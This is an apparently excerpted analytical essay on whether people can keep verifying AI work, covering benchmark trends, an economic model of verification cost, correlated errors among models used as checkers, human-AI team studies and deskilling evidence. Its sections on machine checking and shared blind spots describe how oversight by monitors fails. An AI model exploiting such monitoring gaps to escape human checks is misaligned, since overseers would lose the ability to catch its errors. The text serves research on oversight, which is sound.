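In their July 2026 position paper, Margondai and colleagues argued that machines had quickly passed expert baselines on bounded tasks with clear answers, while people kept an advantage in four areas. Their evidence for the human advantages came largely from 2023 to 2025, so later results are a fair test of how well such advantages last.

On long tasks, the paper cites a simulated company in which the best agents completed about 30% of tasks, and a simulated vending business in which every model sometimes made compounding errors that it could not recover from. Since then, METR's time horizon has reached a working week, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of ordinary computer work. People still lead where the whole job has to meet a professional standard. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models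 on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the best two scored 65% on the staff's marking scheme. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard expected of an employee.

The paper's case for a human advantage in novelty rested mainly on ARC-AGI-2, where it described the best systems as far below the human baseline at the end of 2025. That description was out of date before the paper appeared. Two months after publication, systems saturated ARC-AGI-3, which was designed to be unfamiliar in a new way. ARC Prize has cautioned that saturation shows a real advance in interactive reasoning but does not prove general intelligence. That is a fair caution about what the test measures, but people no longer lead on the test itself.

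The evidence on self-knowledge is mixed. Models have internal signals of doubt but often act on them badly, and they forecast about as well as the best people. To support the human side, the paper says that experts "typically know the boundaries of their competence", but it cites no test that gave people and models the same questions. Humanity's Last Exam cannot provide that comparison, for the reason already given.

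The fourth area combines learning efficiency with physical skill. Children hear or read fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and developers train models on at least a thousand times as many. The gap remains large, but it affects verification only where examples are scarce, such as in a subfield with a few dozen papers and unwritten conventions. Models reviewing *Nature* papers made mistakes about such conventions.

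Humans have lost their measured advantage in novelty and are losing their advantage in long tasks. Their advantage in self-knowledge was never firmly established, and the last of the four areas has little to do with checking.

### From past speed to future speed

Trends have so far predicted progress better than informed opinion has. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March a model had reached roughly 12 hours, and Cotra thought her forecast much too conservative when she looked back on it in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR's November figure of a working week is near the top of her range. Extending the old seven-month doubling time would have given a little under 20 hours. The faster trend since 2023 came closer, because Opus 4.5's horizon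 of 4 hours 49 minutes, doubling every 131 days, would reach about 33 hours after a year.

Predictions of a slowdown have not come true yet. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, estimated growth at about tenfold a year and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year. The reasoning may still prove right, because developers cannot keep increasing that share once it is large.

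The main reply is that this evidence covers only tasks that someone could score. Hong, Burnham and Bye say that test builders choose tasks that are easy to grade and that the latest models can almost do, and that developers then train for them. On this view, fast-rising scores show how quickly developers can reach targets of that kind, and nobody has built the tests that would show slow progress.

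The companies' internal figures support the reply, at least partly. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Real requests are messier, and two months later the company reported that its agents had completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks staff had given them, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

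Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted such data into time horizons. He found that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal horizons at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a year and a half at the latest pace. If horizons in real work grow as fast as those on METR's tasks, they will stay about a year and a half behind. Naam argues that they are growing more slowly, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much less from June to October than the charts implied. If so, the gap will widen, and past speed on benchmarks is a poor guide to when machines will take over the remaining work.

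The record covers only four months, and the comparison relies on METR figures that Naam had to reconstruct from an index of other benchmarks. Nobody timed people on the same internal tasks, some of which may have been impossible. OpenAI also reported that its staff were giving agents increasingly complex work, so the success rate could stay flat even as the agents' ability rose.

Some forecasters nevertheless expect the fast trend to continue. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) judged in November that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027. They mean a system so good that a company would rather depend on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would have to judge which ideas to pursue and which results to believe, work that OpenAI's September post still assigns to people.

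There is little evidence on this kind of judgement. METR's staff rated models clearly below the bar for designing evaluations in 2025 and borderline above it in 2026. Two ratings are too few to establish a trend, but they show that a weakness on a task with no answer key can shrink within a year.

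## Whether people can go on checking machine work

People could stop being useful checkers even if machines never became better judges. Checkers might lose their skill for lack of practice, or machines might produce more work than people can check. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu combine both dangers in an economic model.

### What a check costs

The model gives every task two costs. The cost to automate, *c*_A, is the price of having a machine do the task. It falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, and firms automate a task once it drops below the human wage. The cost to verify, *c*_H, is the price of having a person check the result:

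*c*_H = wage × feedback delay ÷ experience.

The feedback delay is the time until events show whether the work was good. It is milliseconds for a program that fails to run and years for an investment. Catalini, Hui and Wu count it as a cost because whoever approves the work remains responsible for it until the outcome is known. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee the outcome. A firm will pay for a check only if the cost is below its budget, which depends on how much it stands to lose.

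Suppose the budget is 120 and the delay is 3:

| Checker | Wage | Experience | Cost to verify | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 100 | 2 | 150 | No |
| Senior | 150 | 4 | 112.5 | Yes |
| Senior when experts are scarce | 220 | 4 | 165 | No |

A senior expert with twice a junior's experience is the cheaper checker as long as she earns less than twice as much. Catalini, Hui and Wu think top experts' pay may rise faster than their experience. Firms would then leave unchecked many tasks that take a long time to resolve.

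They also expect experience itself to decline, through what they call the missing junior loop. Junior staff learn to judge work by doing routine tasks, and firms automate those tasks first. In the simplified version of the model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work and simulated practice, and a fixed share of it fades each year. It settles at

experience = (routine work + simulated practice) ÷ share lost per year.

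If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and lose 10% of their experience a year, their experience settles at 0.4/0.1 = 4. If machines then take over three quarters of the routine work, it falls to 1. At a wage of 100 and a delay of 3, the cost of a check rises from 75 to 300. To lower it to 120, people would have to spend about 15% of their time on simulated practice. Catalini, Hui and Wu recommend such practice but point out that machines can also learn any task that people can simulate perfectly.

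Experts who keep their skill face what the paper calls the codifier's curse. Whenever an expert corrects a machine's work, she creates an example that developers can use to train her replacement. Refusing to make corrections would not protect her, because a competitor with similar knowledge could sell that knowledge instead.

The claims about wages and experience are hard to reconcile. If pay rises faster than experience, the formula implies that less experienced checkers cost less, so a loss of experience would make checking cheaper. Catalini, Hui and Wu avoid this result by holding the wage fixed when they derive the missing junior loop. They could also assume that experts' pay rises as experts become rarer, a possibility they mention but leave out of the simplified model.

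### A gap of zero with nothing checked

The measurability gap is the share of tasks worth automating minus the share people can afford to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu expect it to widen, because firms can keep adding computing power but not human hours.

The gap is a poor measure of danger, however, because it compares two totals without regard to which tasks they include. Suppose machines can do the first five of ten tasks, and people can check only the last five. Both shares are 50%, so the gap is zero, yet nobody can check anything the machines do. The gap would also be zero if people could check exactly the five tasks that machines do.

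Catalini, Hui and Wu concede that the danger comes from tasks that firms automate but cannot afford to check, which make up 50% of all tasks in the first case and none in the second. They keep the gap as a rough gauge because it equals the share of such tasks once machines can do everything. But they also use the gap in their equation for alignment, or how closely machines follow what people intended. When the gap is zero, the equation implies that alignment rises towards perfection as long as people spend any time on oversight, even if they can check none of the machines' output. Replacing the gap with the share of unchecked automated tasks would fix this without changing the paper's main conclusion.

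A growing volume of work is also less of a threat than the model implies if people only need to know how often machines make mistakes. If an inspector finds no serious fault in a random sample of 300 pieces of work, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the pieces have one. This holds whether the machines produced ten thousand pieces or ten million. But 1% of ten million is 100,000 faulty pieces, so sampling is not enough where a single fault could cause a disaster.

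### Machines that check machines

The model's most questionable assumption is that people do the checking. Two months before the model appeared, Cunningham (2025) predicted in *LLM verification* that documents would soon come with a checklist showing which properties, such as factual accuracy and logical consistency, several language models had verified. He thinks models may be better referees than authors. Machine checking is getting cheaper, as the 90-fold fall in the cost of finding half of the CRED errors shows.

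In Catalini, Hui and Wu's model, a firm chooses the cheaper of a human check and a machine check, and the price of the machine check falls towards zero as computing power grows. But they call machine checking an illusion of safety, because if the machine that checks the work has the same blind spots as the machine that did it, the firm will approve more work without knowing whether it is good. The model multiplies the rate at which machines drift from what people intended by a penalty "much greater than 1". They assume the size of this penalty rather than estimating it.

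The price they put on a machine check also leaves out the wait for feedback, and no amount of computing power can reveal today how a ten-year investment will turn out. Relatedly, Cunningham expects an author's reputation to matter less for qualities that people can judge from the document itself, and more for claims that depend on facts in the world.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured how far models share errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, looked at how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then both accept

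*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, 4% of false claims get past both models. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, 9.8% do. The correlation more than doubles the number of false claims that get past both, but the second model still stops about half of those that the first accepts.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models on five sets of claims, using simple classifiers to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. The average correlation between two models was 0.36 if they came from the same family and 0.26 if they came from different families. Pairing models from different families barely reduced the share of false claims that both accepted, from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier the share rose slightly. A firm choosing a second checker should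 therefore care more about its accuracy than about which company made it.

Gorbett and colleagues can also detect some shared errors without an answer key. They ask two models separately whether sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and whether it is larger. If both models accept both statements, they must share a mistake. But if both consistently get the comparison backwards, they never contradict themselves and the test misses the error. The models judged fixed claims, and the researchers note that errors may be more strongly correlated when one model judges text written by another.

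Larger surveys also found that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

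Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this. The questions came from MMLU, where an audit found 6.5% of the answers to be wrong. If a model scores 87%, up to half of its apparent errors could be right answers marked wrong. Two accurate models would agree on these because both are right, so accurate models in particular would appear to share more errors than they do.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much a panel gains from extra models. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of φ, they are worth about

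*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent votes. The nine models in the test came from seven families and had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Their average correlation was 0.391, so they were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

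Comparable panels of people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 votes. That comparison is rough, because Kohli treated the people as interchangeable and took the majority verdict of 100 people as the truth. Some of the models' shared "errors" may be reasonable disagreements with that majority. But the nine models were also worth only about two votes on a second task with fixed answers, so the use of a human majority as the standard does not explain the whole result.

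Models fail together much more often on some tasks than on others. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. For each of 130 graduate-level science questions, at least one of 52 models gave the right answer, but this helps only someone who can tell which model is right.

A human checker may add more than a second model even if she is no more accurate, because her mistakes differ more from the first model's. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on tasks such as spotting deception and unsafe plans. The correlation between a person's errors and a model's was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time, and the better-performing model was right 65.3%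 of the time. Someone who always knew whether to trust the group or the model would have been right 78.0% of the time.

Nobody has found a reliable way to make that choice. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of tasks, confidence measures and forms of assistance. Even with the best rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 percentage points below those of the person or the model alone, whichever was better. They had chosen tasks on which models scored below 70%. On a task where a model is right 99% of the time, people have at most one case in a hundred to correct.

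### Do people improve a machine's decisions?

A company that gives a person the final say over a machine's work usually hopes the two will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this by combining 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They expressed differences in performance as numbers of standard deviations so they could compare results measured on different scales.

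People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23. The result depended on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's own. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same procedure:

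| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, people are good checkers mainly on tasks they still do better than machines, and letting them make the final decision will reduce accuracy on more and more tasks as machines improve.

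Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. The same researchers have since had AI agents find and analyse newer studies, all of which used generative AI (systems such as language models that produce text or images). By October 2026 this collection contained 1,955 results from 420 papers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). As in the earlier experiments, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

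The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. The human audits of the agents' work were also small. But another set of studies, with almost no overlap and on a different kind of technology, confirmed the earlier finding. Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, which suggests that having a person review the machine's whole answer may be a poor use of that person's time.

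A person can improve on a capable machine, but this is not the usual result in trials. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. A later trial found a modest improvement. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people managed a simulated stock of goods with advice from a language model and a conventional planning program. The three together scored about 10% higher than the program combined with only people or only the language model.

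Averages may also not reflect the reason for keeping a person involved. An airline could accept slightly worse routine decisions from a pilot who prevents one crash. Few of these experiments would detect such a benefit, because they weight all errors roughly equally.

### When the advice is wrong

Checking a machine's work is most valuable when the machine is wrong and the checker notices. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people received advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They overrode 39% of the wrong advice, but also 28% of the right advice. Because right advice was three times as common, about two thirds of their overrides were mistakes. Their final decisions were right about 64% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the machine.

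Showing people more about the advice did not help them tell good advice from bad. With one display, they followed 68% of the right advice and overrode 44% of the wrong advice. With another, they followed 77% and overrode 35%. The second display made people trust the advice more, which raised their accuracy only because the machine was usually right.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found similar behaviour on 122 questions where a model had low confidence. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. They noticed some of the bad suggestions, but far too few for anyone to rely on their checking.

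Help from a machine can even remove the main benefit of a human checker, that she makes different mistakes from the machine. Without help, the people in Shi and colleagues' study got 36.7% of the questions right that one model got wrong. People who saw that model's three best answers, in random order, got only 20.6% of them right. They did better on the questions that the model got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. The researchers did not design this comparison to establish cause and effect, but a second model and a different kind of help gave almost the same result.

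An organisation that wants a second opinion should ask its checker for a verdict before she sees the machine's. This takes longer, and it may be impossible when the machine's work is too long or too hard for her to judge without help.

#### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

Quattrociocchi and Capraro had argued that people can refrain from judging while models cannot. They later tested what happens when a model offers people an answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI system nearly always got wrong.

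In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In another, access to AI reduced the share of right answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100. Offering ten cents for a right answer and taking away ten for a wrong one helped only a little. When the researchers repeated these terms before every question, people with AI declined 8% of the questions, compared with 41% for people without it. Displaying the AI's advice automatically had much the same effect as letting people ask for it.

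Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was wrong, but the participants did not know it was wrong. Someone who has usually had correct answers from AI has a reason to trust it on a film question she can't answer herself, so the experiments do not show that people trust AI more than its usual accuracy justifies. They still show that people can't be relied on to withhold judgement once a machine has given them a confident answer, which weakens the case for counting that ability as a human advantage in work done with AI.

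People trusted automation too much before language models existed. The World Economic Forum opinion piece *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots missed problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts. Error rates were around 55% even when the pilots had the information they needed to catch the mistake.

### Does working with AI reduce skill?

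The missing junior loop predicts that people will get worse at checking as machines take over the practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can highlight suspicious areas on the screen while she works.

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, comparing colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it with those done without it in the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The review reports finding no other direct evidence of lost skill.

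The researchers did not assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed between the two periods. For instance, once AI was available, the patients whom doctors examined without it may have differed from those examined earlier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that other factors might have influenced the findings.

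A Norwegian trial that ran from 2021 to 2025 followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more. This measure differs from the Polish one, so only the changes within each row of the table are comparable.

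| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. Afterwards they seemed to keep part of the gain, but this lasting gain disappeared when the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. The experienced doctors' performance did not change significantly at any stage. Their results make a fall as large as the Polish one unlikely but do not rule out a smaller one.

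The trial provides less evidence about trainees. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show whether their own skill had changed. Other studies are more encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI went on to do better colonoscopies, but the study was retrospective and included only six people. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls another study's results on long-term learning with AI a "reassuring signal".

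The evidence that AI reduces skill is therefore weak, at least over months. It is also a limited test of the missing junior loop, because that model concerns people who stop doing the work. A doctor with AI still holds the instrument and looks at every image, so she keeps practising, and the AI may teach her what to look for. The World Economic Forum piece gives the example of a lawyer who spends years approving contracts that a machine drafted. Such a lawyer might lose more skill than the Polish doctors did, but the piece contains no measurements of this. It suggests that organisations should require regular practice without the machine, as airlines do with pilots.

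### Reasons to keep a human checker that do not rest on accuracy

One reason is that somebody has to pay when the work goes wrong. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue that a firm which bears only part of the harm from its mistakes will spend too little on checking. Stricter liability or compulsory insurance would raise its checking budget. If the budget in the earlier example rose from 120 to 170, even the scarce senior at 165 would be worth hiring. They expect firms to start selling guaranteed results, and experts to move to the companies that back the guarantees.

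Liability protects human checkers' jobs only indirectly. An injured customer needs someone with money to sue, but that can be a company where no person checked the work. An insurer that found machine checks more reliable might charge more when a person could overrule them. Liability therefore keeps people checking only while insurers and courts believe human review reduces the risk, or while the law requires it.

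European law already requires human oversight in some cases. According to the World Economic Forum piece, the EU's data-protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The reason is legitimacy. Someone who loses a benefit may want to put her case to a person who can be moved by it and has to answer for the decision, even if a machine would decide such cases more accurately on average.

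This reason depends partly on skill. Regulators have said that a token review does not satisfy the data-protection law, because the reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and enough knowledge to weigh the evidence. If people lose that knowledge, the review becomes a formality, and the person who lost the benefit has little reason to accept it. She needs a reviewer who understands the case, even if that reviewer is no more accurate than the machine.

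People may also keep a role in checking because they know what they wanted. Catalini, Hui and Wu describe future firms as a sandwich, in which people say what they want, machines do the work, and people check it. Instructions always leave something out. For example, a man who asks a machine to draft his wedding speech may not mention that a story about his late father would upset his mother. An independent checker could not find this fault unless someone told it about his mother.

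He could tell the machine, and a machine that knew the family well might predict his choice better than he could explain it. People also misjudge what is good for them, as the owner of the uncomfortable desk did for months. But even a perfect prediction would not give the machine the right to approve the speech. On questions of taste and purpose, a checker has to predict the customer's own verdict. The customer does not have the same authority on questions of fact. A town can reject a bridge design because people dislike its shape, but their approval is no evidence that the bridge will carry traffic.
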